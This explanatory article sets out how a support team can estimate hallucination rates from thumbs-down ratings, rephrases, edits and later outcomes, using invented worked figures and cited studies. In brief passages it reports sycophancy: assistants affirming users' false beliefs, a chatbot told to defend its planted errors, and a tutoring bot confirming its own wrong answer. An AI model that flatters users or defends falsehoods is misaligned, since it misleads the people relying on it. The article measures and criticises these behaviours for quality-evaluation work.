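Some users give false answers a thumbs-up. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. A model flagged those that might distort a user's view of reality, most often because the assistant had agreed with a belief it should have questioned. Users gave the flagged conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. The same was true of conversations in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief as a result.

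Ratings were well below average when users had taken actions that conflicted with their own values, for example when they sent a message Claude had drafted and then regretted it. This is consistent with users giving lower ratings when they notice harm. The study couldn't test how the same people would have rated a more accurate reply, and each rating covered a whole conversation. Many of the conversations were about personal matters, such as what a partner was thinking, and few of the flagged conversations contained invented facts.

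Support customers may have similar preferences. Someone who asks, "I can still get my money back after six weeks, right?" will be happier with a yes than with the actual rule. A team that uses customer ratings to train or select models may therefore reward such errors. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), about a GPT-4o update trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, notes that user feedback can favour agreeable responses.

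### What a count of thumbs-down can show

In the invented company, customers give a thumbs-down to 3% of hallucinated answers and 0.3% of sound ones. They may dislike a sound answer because it is slow or confusing, or because it correctly tells them they can't have a refund.

| | Thumbs-down | No thumbs-down | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hallucinated answers | 120 | 3,880 | 4,000 |
| Sound answers | 288 | 95,712 | 96,000 |
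| Total | 408 | 99,592 | 100,000 |

Sensitivity is 3%, and precision is 29% (120 of 408). Complaints are a good place to look for errors, because a reviewer who checks all 408 finds 120 hallucinated answers, compared with about 16 in a random sample of the same size. But the complaint rate doesn't reliably show how common errors are, since customers complain about 0.4% of answers, a tenth of the true hallucination rate.

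Letting users choose a reason for a thumbs-down can raise precision but lower sensitivity. Suppose they choose "factually wrong" for 60% of the thumbs-down on hallucinated answers and 10% of those on sound ones. If the team counts only these reports, it gets 72 correct reports and about 29 false alarms, so precision rises to 71% but sensitivity falls to 1.8%. The team should therefore review the "factually wrong" reports first and then a sample of the rest, because the rest include 48 hallucinated answers.

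The correction for sensitivity and specificity that works for judge models is nearly useless here. In theory, it recovers the true hallucination rate of 4% from the 408 complaints. But if customers gave a thumbs-down to 0.4% of sound answers instead of 0.3%, the same 408 complaints would imply a hallucination rate of only 0.3%. To tell whether customers reject 0.3% or 0.4% of sound answers, the team would need to review thousands of answers, and it could then use that review to estimate the hallucination rate directly.

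Changes over time are hard to interpret too. Suppose that complaints fall from 408 to 354 a week. Each of these explanations produces exactly that total:

| What changed | Hallucinated answers | Complaints about them | Complaints about sound answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Half as many errors | 2,000 | 60 | 294 |
| Customers rate 13% less often | 4,000 | 104 | 250 |
| Errors are more convincing, so customers report 1.65% of them | 4,000 | 66 | 288 |
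| Errors are half again as common, but customers report only 1.2% of them | 6,000 | 72 | 282 |

Chance is a fifth possibility. Even if the underlying complaint rate stayed the same, a drop this large from one week to the next would happen about one time in 40. Halving the number of hallucinated answers would therefore produce a drop in the weekly count that is barely distinguishable from chance.

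The team can check some of these explanations against other data. If customers have become less willing to rate, the number of thumbs-up should fall as well. The team should also record when it moves or redesigns the buttons. More convincing errors are harder to identify because complaints and thumbs-up might both look normal. The team can distinguish such errors from a real improvement by spot-checking a random sample before and after the change, if the sample is large enough.

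The people who leave ratings can also change. *Who's in Charge?* suggests that as models improve, users may have fewer simple failures to complain about, so other problems make up a growing share of rated conversations. If the team randomly assigns customers to two versions of the assistant in the same week, this shift affects both equally. Even then, better ratings could mean either fewer errors or more convincing ones.

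A useful change may even increase complaints. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, everyone saw answers from the same set, but people who had search results gave the system an overall score of about 3.3 out of 5, compared with 3.55 from people who had none. Two-thirds of those answers contained hallucinations, so the drop would probably be smaller for a more accurate system. If complaints rise after a support team adds source links to its answers, that doesn't prove the answers have got worse.

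### Verifying a report and turning it into a test

When a customer reports an answer, the software should save the conversation, the help pages as they stood at the time, the versions of the model and prompt, and any comment the customer wrote. A help page may change within days, and without the old copy a reviewer can't tell whether the assistant misread it or repeated it accurately.

The reviewer then checks the claims against the evidence and treats the customer's correction as another claim to verify. Customers can be wrong, or right about something that applies only to them. In an example from the study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, a user asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan, which doesn't make the first recipe wrong. A model used in the study classified 47.9% of complaints as containing something that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. A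 person who reviewed 165 of these classifications agreed with 86% of them.

At ten minutes each, the 408 complaints would take 68 hours a week. The team can start with reports that mention money, safety or legal rights, and group those that describe the same error. It is useful to give each report one of a few outcomes:

- The assistant hallucinated, and the team should write a test.
- The help page was wrong or out of date, and someone should correct it.
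- The answer was accurate, but the customer disliked the policy or the wording.
- The evidence doesn't settle the matter, so the reviewer should ask someone who knows, such as the billing team.

After confirming a report, the company should also look for the same false claim in other answers. It receives only one correct report for every 33 hallucinated answers, so other customers may well have read the same mistake and believed it. The company could search its logs for refund answers that mention 60 days and write to the customers who received them. This is probably the most valuable use of a single report, because it reaches people who would never have complained.

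To turn the report into a test, the team removes personal details and saves the question with the relevant help page. It also records the false claim ("the refund period is 60 days") and the correct one ("the refund period is 30 days"). The test then checks whether a new version repeats the error and whether it makes any others, since it might get the period right but invent a cancellation fee. As in other tests, the team should also count abstentions.

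One attempt isn't enough to confirm a fix, since a model's answers vary. A version that repeats the error 10% of the time would pass a single attempt 90% of the time, but would pass 20 in a row only about 12% of the time. The team should also vary the wording of the question and ask about related rules, such as refunds on monthly plans, in case the fix works only for the customer's exact wording.

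If a judge model scores the test, it needs a description of the original error. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro choose the better of two revised answers without giving it the complaint. In cases where only the revision based on the complaint had fixed a planted error, the judge chose that revision 81% of the time when the smaller model had written both, but only 55% when the larger model had. The larger model could fix most errors unaided, so the remaining errors may have been the hardest to spot. The judge was much more reliable when it received a description of the error and had to decide only whether the new answer had fixed it.

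Tests from reports belong with the hard cases, which the team reports separately from the random sample of customer questions.

### OpenAI's tests from flagged conversations

OpenAI tests new models on de-identified ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models flagged a factual error. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI measured how often the model made any error and how often it repeated the one the user had flagged. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures, especially at settings with very little reasoning. OpenAI warns that the error rates on this test don't describe ordinary use.

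OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes how the company scored an earlier version of this test. A grading model with web access looked for factual errors, and OpenAI calculated the share of claims that were false and the share of responses with at least one false claim. The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* (2026), reports that the model made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on flagged conversations and 52.5% fewer on difficult medical, legal and financial prompts.

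OpenAI has published similar comparisons for other models in *Introducing GPT-5.4*, in the GPT-5.5 system card and in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the August updates:

| New model | Compared with | Result on flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2 | Claims 33% less likely to be false, responses 18% less likely to contain an error |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | Claims 23% more likely to be correct, responses with an error 3% less often |
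| GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.5 Instant | Error rates about 60% lower |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (August) | GPT-5.5 Instant | Error rates about 30% lower |

For GPT-5.5, the accuracy of individual claims improved much more than that of whole responses. OpenAI attributes this to the model making more claims per response. If "23% more likely to be correct" means that a claim is 23% less likely to be false, and errors are independent, this pattern would require about a quarter more claims per response. A user who flags every answer containing an error would hardly have noticed the improvement.

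A test built from flagged conversations can also favour the new model. Suppose two versions of the support assistant each hallucinate on 4% of all questions, but not always on the same ones. The team builds a test from the old version's confirmed errors and runs both versions on it. The old version gets 75% of the questions wrong again, while the new one gets 50% wrong. The new version appears to make a third fewer errors, although both hallucinate equally often overall. A test built from the new version's errors would favour the old one.

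The GPT-5.5 Instant card says the flagged conversations came from users of "prior models" but doesn't name those models. If GPT-5.3 Instant made many of the flagged errors, this effect could account for part of the 37.3% reduction. The support team can limit the problem by collecting reports on both versions while they run side by side and using equal numbers of confirmed errors from each.

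## Implicit feedback from what users do next

Few users click a thumbs-down, but a team can infer implicit feedback from what every user does after reading an answer, even if they only close the window. This feedback takes no extra effort from users and covers far more answers than ratings do. However, users don't intend these actions as judgments of whether an answer is true.

Researchers usually count typed complaints as implicit feedback too. A customer who writes "No, your help page says 30 days" states the problem openly, but in the conversation rather than through a feedback tool, so software still has to find the message among thousands of others and work out which answer it refers to.

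### What else could cause each signal

| What the user does | Why a hallucination could cause it | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrases the question | The answer looked wrong | The question was vague, or the user wants more detail |
| Corrects the answer | The user knows the right fact | The user is mistaken or is adding a new requirement |
| Asks again another day | The advice didn't work | The user forgot the answer |
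| Regenerates the answer | The user doubts the first version | The user wants a different tone or length |
| Edits the answer | It contains a false statement | House style, missing detail or legal wording |
| Copies the answer | The user wants to show someone the error | The answer was useful, or the user believes a false one |
| Switches to another model | The first model made a mistake | Speed, price or a usage limit |
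| Leaves | The user gave up | The user got what they needed |
| Asks for a person | The answer seemed wrong | Only staff can do what the user wants |

When a user leaves a conversation, the reason is especially ambiguous. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025), which examined transcripts of real chats, notes that a person may leave because they got the response they wanted or because they gave up.

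Some signals are useful for purposes other than detecting hallucinations. OpenAI trains GPT-5's router, which chooses between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, partly on when users switch models. This helps the router learn which model people want for a task, but when someone switches because the reasoning model is slow, the switch isn't evidence about whether its answers are true.

These signals also depend on the user. In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026), developers who had accepted a larger share of earlier suggestions were more likely to accept a new one. A rejected answer is also not necessarily wrong. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) reports that in 46 of 315 quiz conversations, students ignored correct suggestions and then answered incorrectly.

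### Extracting signals from the log

The team first has to define each event precisely. *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (Liang, Agarwal and Cheruku, 2026) reports that the share of chats at Adobe with a "meaningful action" ranged from 7.6% to 40.5%, depending on which actions counted. For the support assistant, the team could count a message as a rephrase if it asks for the same information as the previous question and is sent within 30 minutes of it.

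Each event also needs an identifier that links it to a specific answer. When people exported a design from Adobe's chat assistant, the software recorded the export in a new session, so these users seemed to have abandoned the chat, and the measured abandonment rate of 59.5% was too high. Liang, Agarwal and Cheruku propose storing the identifier of the original search with every later action. They also suggest a separate category for cases in which the user neither used the result nor signalled a problem, instead of counting these as successes or failures.

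Next, a language model classifies the user's following message. It needs the original question and the answer as well as the message. After the assistant wrongly tells a customer that refunds are available for 60 days, the next message might be any of these:

- "How long do I have to ask for my money back?" is a rephrase.
- "Your help page says 30 days" is a correction.
- "I meant the monthly plan" adds a requirement that the first question lacked.
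- "Where do I click?" moves on to the next step, and suggests that the customer believes the answer.

Users may rephrase a request to adjust a result or because the first result was irrelevant, and software that only measures how similar two messages are could easily confuse the two. In August 2026, 44.4% of Adobe's chat users reformulated their request, compared with 33.1% of people searching its template gallery. The researchers think most chat users were adjusting a design ("make it bluer"), while gallery users were searching again because the results were irrelevant, so they don't conclude that the chat assistant was worse. They infer this because most chat requests never triggered a template search. Labelling a sample of messages would be a useful check.

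The support team should check its own classifier against human labels, as it would a judge model, and include messages where the classifier found no signal.

Finally, the team needs a baseline for each kind of question. Suppose customers normally rephrase after 16% of answers about billing and 6% of answers about passwords. A rate of 12% would then be low for billing but twice the usual rate for passwords. A small group can also show a high rate by chance. If the team has only 50 password answers, there is about an 8% chance that customers will rephrase after six or more of them, even if the usual rate hasn't changed.

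### How well software finds feedback in conversations

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied this classification problem in two public collections of chats, mostly with models from 2023. In LMSYS, people were mainly testing and comparing models. WildChat comes from a free chat service that people used for everyday tasks. The researchers sorted messages into positive feedback, no feedback and four kinds of negative feedback:

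- rephrasing the earlier request
- pointing out that the answer was wrong, without a correction
- pointing out that it was wrong, with a correction
- asking for clarification or missing information.

Users may rephrase a question or ask for clarification even when the answer was accurate. One of the paper's examples of implicit feedback, "Could you label y-axis in this plot?", concerns an omission rather than a false claim. A count of negative feedback therefore includes much more than suspected hallucinations.

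The researchers labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS and 34 from WildChat. Two of them independently labelled about half the conversations. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback and 0.60 on the exact category.

Negative feedback was common in later turns, while praise was rare. In LMSYS, 43 of 74 second messages contained feedback, as did 24 of 25 messages from the fifth onwards. In WildChat, 30 of 34 second messages already did. Satisfied users probably stop writing sooner, so the rise in LMSYS doesn't prove that later answers contain more errors.

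The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini label the same messages. When it judged only whether a message contained feedback, its precision was 61.1% and its sensitivity 35.9%. In the data behind those figures, 67% of the messages contained feedback, so flagging every message would have given higher precision and missed nothing. In a separate test with three labels (positive, negative and none), its precision for negative feedback was 29.9% and its sensitivity 58.2%.

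The exact scores deserve little weight, because the share of messages with feedback ranges from about a quarter to more than four-fifths depending on which of the paper's tables is used. GPT-4o-mini is also small and old, and a current model would probably do better. But the results are a good reason to check a classifier by hand before plotting its output on a dashboard. Typed corrections are worth finding because, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue, they can reveal problems that judge models miss.

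Liu, Zhang and Choi looked for other causes of negative feedback. Refusals made up less than 3% of responses and were about as common before negative feedback as elsewhere, so they don't explain much of it. Poor questions may explain some of it. In LMSYS, requests that led to negative feedback were less specific than average, but the researchers found no such pattern in WildChat.

Users sometimes praised a model for complying with an improper request, and some used praise to encourage it to go further. A team that treats "Great job!" as evidence of a good answer will therefore reward some answers the model should have refused to give.

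### The rephrasing calculation

Suppose customers of the support company rephrase their question or send a correction after 25% of hallucinated answers and 10% of sound ones. This example uses invented rates and assumes for now that the software identifies every such message correctly.

| | Rephrase or correction | Neither | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hallucinated answers | 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
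| Sound answers | 9,600 | 86,400 | 96,000 |
| Total | 10,600 | 89,400 | 100,000 |

Sensitivity is 25%, compared with 3% for the thumbs-down. Precision is 1,000 of 10,600, or 9.4%, more than twice the base rate of 4%, so the signal helps the team choose what to review. A reviewer who checks 400 of these answers at random should find about 38 hallucinated ones, compared with 16 in a random sample of all answers. But a rephrase can't show that a particular answer is wrong, because more than 90% of the answers with a signal are sound. If the team automatically withdrew every answer that a customer rephrased or corrected, it would lose 9,600 sound ones a week.

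Separating corrections from rephrases makes the signal more useful. Suppose 120 of the 1,000 messages after hallucinated answers are corrections, compared with 192 of the 9,600 after sound answers. Then 38% of corrections follow a hallucinated answer, compared with only 8.6% of rephrases. The team should read all 312 corrections first, then a sample of the rest.

A real classifier also makes mistakes. If it finds 80% of the rephrases and corrections but wrongly reports one after 5% of the other answers, it will flag 950 hallucinated answers and 12,000 sound ones. Precision falls from 9.4% to 7.3%.

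Like the complaint rate, the weekly rate of rephrases and corrections is a poor measure of the hallucination rate. If hallucinations doubled from 4% to 8% of answers, the share of answers followed by a rephrase or correction would rise only from 10.6% to 11.2%. A redesign that made it easier to type another question could cause the same rise.

### What edits reveal about errors

When an assistant drafts text for a user to finish, the team can compare the draft with the final version. An edit seems like stronger evidence than a rephrase, because the user has presumably read the passage they changed. However, few studies test whether the edited passages were false.

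*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians used software that listened to appointments and drafted the notes. The physicians rated 356 drafts and found hallucinations in 41 (11.5%). The software's vendor separately measured edits to 960 notes and found that physicians typically changed 9% of the words and left 143 notes (14.9%) untouched.

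The amount of editing varied widely by physician, from an average of 1.9% of words to 69.3%. Heavier editing also didn't correspond to more reported errors. All 26 rated notes in otolaryngology (ear, nose and throat medicine) got a perfect score, yet specialists in that field typically changed 34% of the words. Family doctors changed about 8%, although some of their notes contained serious errors. The comparison is rough, because it involves only three otolaryngologists and the researchers hadn't yet matched the ratings and edits of individual notes. Still, it suggests that the amount of editing may not be a reliable measure of a draft's accuracy.

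One reason is that people edit for many purposes. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, used software to compare drafts and final notes word by word, then had people read each change in context. Clinicians corrected facts, but they also added specialist detail, changed how certain a diagnosis sounded, replaced patients' expressions with medical terms and shortened the text. For example, changing a dose of "one pump" of an epilepsy drug to "500 mg" probably fixes an error, while changing "epilepsy" to "refractory focal epilepsy" makes a true statement more specific. A count of changed words can't distinguish corrections from added detail. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* found that clinicians also edit to meet legal and billing requirements.

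Studies of programmers have the same limitation. *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (Liang, Bairathi and colleagues, 2026) followed edits by more than 1,000 developers, who abandoned 31% of the AI-written code within 15 minutes of accepting it. Over half of the recorded edits changed what the code did, and 14% improved its quality, for example by fixing syntax errors or adding comments. The researchers had no tests to run on the code, so they couldn't tell whether the abandoned code was faulty or merely unsuitable. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and one described having more to fix in "code conventions, code style".

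A support company whose staff edit the assistant's drafts should therefore check what changed before counting an edit as an error. Changes to numbers, dates and names are a sensible place to start, since changing "60 days" to "30 days" matters more than making the greeting friendlier.

### False answers that look like successes

Customers who believe a false answer behave like satisfied customers. They may copy the answer, thank the assistant and leave. In the rephrasing example, 3,000 of the 4,000 hallucinated answers were followed by neither a rephrase nor a correction. A dashboard that counts an answer as good when neither follows would count all 3,000 as good.

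If a team counts copies as a sign of quality, its best scores can come from the users who were misled most. For *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), Liu, Zhou and colleagues planted errors in a chatbot's responses and recorded what 77 people did with them. When planning a trip, people who kept many of the errors often copied and pasted five or six times a minute, usually whole paragraphs without changes. Those who kept few errors copied one to three times and sometimes edited the text afterwards.

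Even users who doubt an answer may accept it. In a task about surviving on the moon, nine people hesitated and asked follow-up questions such as "But there is no air on the moon?", yet still relied heavily on the chatbot's wrong answers. One wrote that the chatbot had "convinced me". The researchers had instructed the chatbot to defend its errors, so an ordinary assistant might back down more often. The 15-minute time limit may also have encouraged copying. Everyone received false content, so the experiment can't show how often people copy correct answers.

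An assistant can also reinforce its own mistake. In an example from *EduWild* (2026), a study of chatbots configured by teachers, a student asks for the derivative of *x*³. The bot answers 3*x* instead of 3*x*², then confirms the wrong answer when the student repeats it. A classifier would probably label the student's message as agreement.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews an experiment in which adding explanations to answers reduced follow-up questions but made people rely more on incorrect answers. If the support company added explanations, it might see fewer rephrases and wrongly conclude that accuracy had improved. The review also found few direct studies of how consumers respond to hallucinations from companies' own assistants.

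For some questions, rephrasing may even be more common after correct answers. Suppose that 1,000 customers ask for a refund after the deadline. The assistant correctly refuses 960 of them and wrongly promises a refund to the other 40. If 30% of the refused customers try again with different wording, but only 5% of those promised a refund do, there will be 288 rephrases after correct answers and 2 after hallucinated ones. Rephrasing then has a precision of 0.7% as a sign of hallucination, even though 4% of all the answers are hallucinated. A team that chose the version of the assistant with fewer rephrases would favour whichever one made more false promises.

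The team should therefore include copied answers and chats that ended without complaint in its random spot checks. Liang, Agarwal and Cheruku also recommend reporting that confident wrong answers users never check are a known blind spot.

### Outcomes that arrive later

Some errors have effects outside the chat. The support company could look for repeat contacts about the same problem, rejected refund claims, reversed payments and cancellations. There appear to be few published tests of how well such outcomes detect hallucinations, so a team would have to measure their precision itself.

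To do this, it links each outcome to earlier chats by the same customer and has a reviewer check the answers. Rejected refund requests are good candidates because the reason for the rejection ("applied too late") indicates which statement in the answer to check. The outcome alone doesn't show that the answer was wrong, because customers can misapply a correct answer or miss a deadline. In *Do Students Rely on AI?*, students followed correct guidance but still reached a wrong solution in 66 of 315 conversations.

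The team also has to decide how long to wait. A longer window catches more of the consequences of hallucinations, but also more unrelated events. If 1% of customers contact support each week about something unrelated, counting every contact within four weeks would wrongly flag about 3,800 sound answers, almost as many as the 4,000 hallucinated ones. Counting only contacts about the same topic removes most of these. Even then, the evidence may arrive weeks after the answer.

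Delayed outcomes can reveal errors that no individual customer discovers. Suppose the company randomly assigns customers who ask about refunds before the deadline to two versions of the assistant, with 2,000 customers in each group. Later, 50% of the customers who used the old version claim a refund, compared with 44% of those who used the new one. Chance would rarely produce a gap this large. The new version may be telling some customers that their plans aren't refundable, or it may be solving the problems that made them want a refund. Reviewers need to read a sample of its answers to find out.

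### The privacy cost of logging

Collecting more detailed signals requires observing users more closely. Liu, Zhou and colleagues had participants install a browser extension that recorded mouse movements, scrolling, key presses, copying, deletions and pauses of more than three seconds. The software used by Liang, Bairathi and colleagues saved a developer's working file whenever the developer paused for one second. The browser study's participants gave informed consent and received $25 each, but a customer with a billing question probably doesn't expect that kind of monitoring.

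The team can often record an action without its content. When users copied or pasted text, the browser extension logged the text's length. For most purposes, the support company needs only the time, the answer's identifier and the fact that the customer copied something. It doesn't need to log key presses, which could include a password or a message that the customer decided not to send.

Classifying a user's next message requires its text, which may contain names, addresses or details of a dispute. Liang, Bairathi and colleagues ran two automatic tools to remove personal information from their data, but say only that this makes it less likely that any remains. Such tools can also remove details a reviewer needs. If the software deletes the purchase date from a refund question, the reviewer can't tell whether the customer was still within the 30-day refund period.

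Delayed outcomes increase the privacy risk because the company has to keep chats linked to customers for weeks or months and combine them with payment records. It can replace names with random codes, restrict who can match the codes to customers, and delete the link when the waiting period ends. It should also tell customers what it records. If a signal provides little information beyond what random spot checks provide, the company should stop collecting it.

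## When the four methods disagree

In a normal week, the support company gets very different figures for the same 100,000 answers. The judge flags 8% of them. Customers give a thumbs-down to 0.4%, and rephrase or send a correction after 10.6%. Reviewers find hallucinations in about 4% of a random sample. These figures are compatible because each method measures something different. Weeks when only one figure changes are harder to interpret.

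### A weekly routine

The judge first scores every answer, which costs about $175 a week, or a random sample if the checks are more expensive. The team then has time for about 400 reviews. Some should go to complaints and typed corrections, which lead quickly to real errors. The rest should go to random samples, because only those show how common errors are. At the invented rates from earlier sections, the queue might look like this:

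| Source | Available per week | Reviews | Expected hallucinated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Complaints marked "factually wrong" | 101 | 100 | 71 |
| Corrections typed in the chat | 312 | 60 | 23 |
| Random sample of answers the judge flagged | 8,000 | 80 | 32 |
| Random sample of answers the judge passed | 92,000 | 160 | 1 or 2 |
| Total | | 400 | About 128 |

Reviewers should label each answer before they learn why it is in the queue, because a complaint would make them expect an error. They can read the customer's comment afterwards, in case it points to evidence they missed.

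Plain rephrases get no share of the review budget because only 8.6% of them follow a hallucinated answer. They are more useful when combined with the judge's flags. If the two signals are independent among hallucinated answers and among sound ones, about 1,280 answers a week have both a flag and a rephrase or correction, and 63% of those are hallucinated. The team could move some reviews to these answers, but it would only find errors that the judge already catches, whereas a typed correction can reveal an error that the judge missed.

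The hallucination rate comes only from the two random samples, weighted by their share of traffic. If reviewers find 32 hallucinated answers among the flagged ones and 1 among the others, the estimate is

0.08 × 32/80 + 0.92 × 1/160 = 3.2% + 0.6% = 3.8%

Targeting 160 of the 400 reviews, instead of using them all for the random samples, raises the standard error from 0.66 to about 0.8 percentage points. In about one week in four, the reviewers will find no errors among the passed answers, so the team should average the rate over four weeks, which halves the standard error.

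Dividing all 128 hallucinations found by the 400 reviews would give a rate of 32%, eight times the true one. That figure also depends on how the team divides its reviews between flagged and passed answers. Moving 50 reviews from passed answers to flagged ones would raise it to 37% without any change in the assistant.

Epidemiologists have the same problem with people who volunteer for testing. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) simulates a population of 500 people, 100 of whom are infected. Of the 157 who volunteer for a test, 51 are positive, or 32%. In a random sample of 50, 11 are positive, or 22%, much closer to the true 20%.

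The volunteers' results can still be used if each one counts only for itself. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for this. In the simulated population, 39 people in the random sample had not volunteered, and 6 of them were positive. Scaling that up to all 343 non-volunteers gives about 53 cases, and adding the 51 cases already known among the volunteers gives 104. The support team could treat fully reviewed complaints in the same way, but it would gain little, because with a simple random sample of 400 answers, knowing 120 of the 4,000 errors in advance would reduce the standard error by less than 2%.

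Confirmed errors from every source then become tests. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, prioritizing those that affect users most. Many of the 128 confirmed errors each week will be repeats, so one test for each distinct error is enough. The guide also advises teams to sort through feedback constantly and read a sample of conversations every week. It compares the methods to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. That works only if the methods miss different errors, and a plausible false answer can get past both the judge and the customer.

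### Complaints rise but the judge's flags don't

The team should first check exactly what the judge received for some of the conversations that it passed but customers complained about. If the help page was out of date, the judge may have correctly confirmed that the answer matched it. If the evidence was fine, the customers may be unhappy about a new policy or slower service.

The next step is to break down the judge's flags by product, software version and conversation length, because an average can hide a serious fault. Suppose a fault affects 0.8% of the support assistant's answers and raises their hallucination rate from 4% to 40%. The judge's overall flag rate would rise only from 8% to 8.2%, which nobody would notice, even though the judge would flag 35% of the 800 affected answers.

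Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a fault that started on this scale. It was one of the bugs that made Claude's responses worse in August and early September 2025, and it sent requests to the wrong type of server. At first it affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, but in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users were affected much more than others. The early complaints looked like normal variation, and the company's evaluations didn't capture the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported.

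Something similar happened in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding tool to three changes. One was meant to discard the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it did so on every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed code reviews, automated tests and internal use, and two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. Another change was an instruction to keep replies short. It had passed several weeks of testing, but when Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations to investigate the complaints, one showed a 3% drop.

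Anthropic says that users' reports and reproducible examples led it to the causes. These cases are a good reason for the support team to run its test questions through the live assistant as well as the development copy. Anthropic similarly decided to have more of its staff use the exact public version of the tool. The faults affected quality in general, so these cases don't measure how many hallucinations a test suite misses.

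### When a judge prefers the answer with the error

A judge and a complaint can also support opposite conclusions about which of two answers is better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues investigated this in a September 2026 study of how much complaints help models repair answers. They began with 500 hard questions, such as software, maths and logic problems, and answers from OpenAI's o3. A model then made four faulty copies of each answer. One reversed cause and effect, one left out an essential detail, one replaced a name or number, and one inverted a piece of logic. The model also wrote a short complaint for each copy explaining how to fix it.

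Gemini 3 Flash repaired 95.6% of the faulty answers when given the complaint and 86.3% without it, while the repair rate of the much smaller Qwen3-8B rose by more than 30 percentage points. Vaguer complaints helped less. A complaint that identified the problem but not the solution raised the repair rate by about 6 percentage points for Gemini and 17 for Qwen, and one that only said "wrong" raised it by about 3 and 10 points. Complaints from real conversations raised it by 19 points for Gemini and 27 for Qwen.

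The researchers then had Gemini 3.1 Pro choose the better of the two revisions without showing it the complaint. On the real conversations, it chose the revision made without the complaint more often, by 55% to 33% for the larger model and 52% to 35% for the smaller one. The rest were ties. A team that looked only at this result would conclude that user feedback makes answers worse.

In many of these pairs, both revisions had fixed the problem, so the judge could reasonably have chosen either. The researchers then looked only at pairs in which the revision made with the complaint had fixed the problem and the other had not. On real conversations, the judge chose the revision that fixed the problem in 34% of 215 cases for the larger model and 54% of 274 for the smaller one. On planted errors, it chose that revision in 55% of cases for the larger model and 81% for the smaller one.

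The judge failed even though it could usually detect the planted errors. When a judge compared each original answer with its faulty copy, it preferred the original at least 96.6% of the time. Those two texts were nearly identical apart from the error, whereas the two revisions could also differ in tone, layout and length. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that stylistic polish often outweighed the correction.

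They also found that a model judges less well on problems it can't solve alone. Gemini 3 Flash, acting as the judge, chose between revisions by the smaller model. It picked the repaired answer 88% of the time when it could fix the same error unaided, but 72% when it had needed the complaint to do so. A complaint may therefore contain information that the judge lacks.

Models did much of the labelling in this study, and the evidence from real conversations is weaker than the evidence from planted errors. The 34% and 54% figures depend on a model's decisions about which revisions had fixed the problem. People agreed with those decisions only weakly (a kappa of 0.24, against 0.81 for planted errors), so the judge may sometimes have been right to prefer the other answer. Nobody checked the judge's preferences by hand, because the answers were too long and covered too many specialised subjects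 for people to compare reliably.

The results on planted errors are more trustworthy, and they are bad enough to affect how a team chooses between versions. If a judge generally prefers a new version of the support assistant, but that version still promises refunds for 60 days, the team should give the confirmed error more weight than the judge's preference.

### The judge's flags rise but customers seem content

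Customer satisfaction is weak evidence that the judge is wrong, because most people who receive a hallucinated answer never complain. The quickest check is to run the current judge on answers it scored a month ago, which costs less than a dollar for 400 answers. If its verdicts on the same answers and evidence have changed, the provider may have updated the model or someone may have edited the prompt.

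If the old verdicts haven't changed, the judge may be struggling with something new, such as a rewritten help page, or the assistant may have got worse. Suppose flags rise from 8,000 to 12,000 a week. Either of these explanations would produce that total:

| What changed | Hallucinated answers | Share of flags that are right | Expected errors in 80 flagged reviews |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| More false alarms | 4,000 | 27% | 21 |
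| More hallucinations | 9,333 | 62% | 50 |

One week's reviews are enough to tell these cases apart. Complaints are less reliable. In the second case, they would normally rise from 408 to about 550, but they would not rise at all if the 5,333 extra errors were so convincing that customers complained about them no more often than about sound answers (0.3%).

### Only the random sample finds errors

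Suppose the judge's flags, complaints and rephrases are all at their usual level, but the reviewers find six hallucinated answers in their sample of 160 that the judge passed, instead of the usual one or two. Chance alone would produce six or more only about once in 300 weeks. Scaled up to all the answers the judge passed, that is roughly 3,450 missed hallucinations instead of the usual 800.

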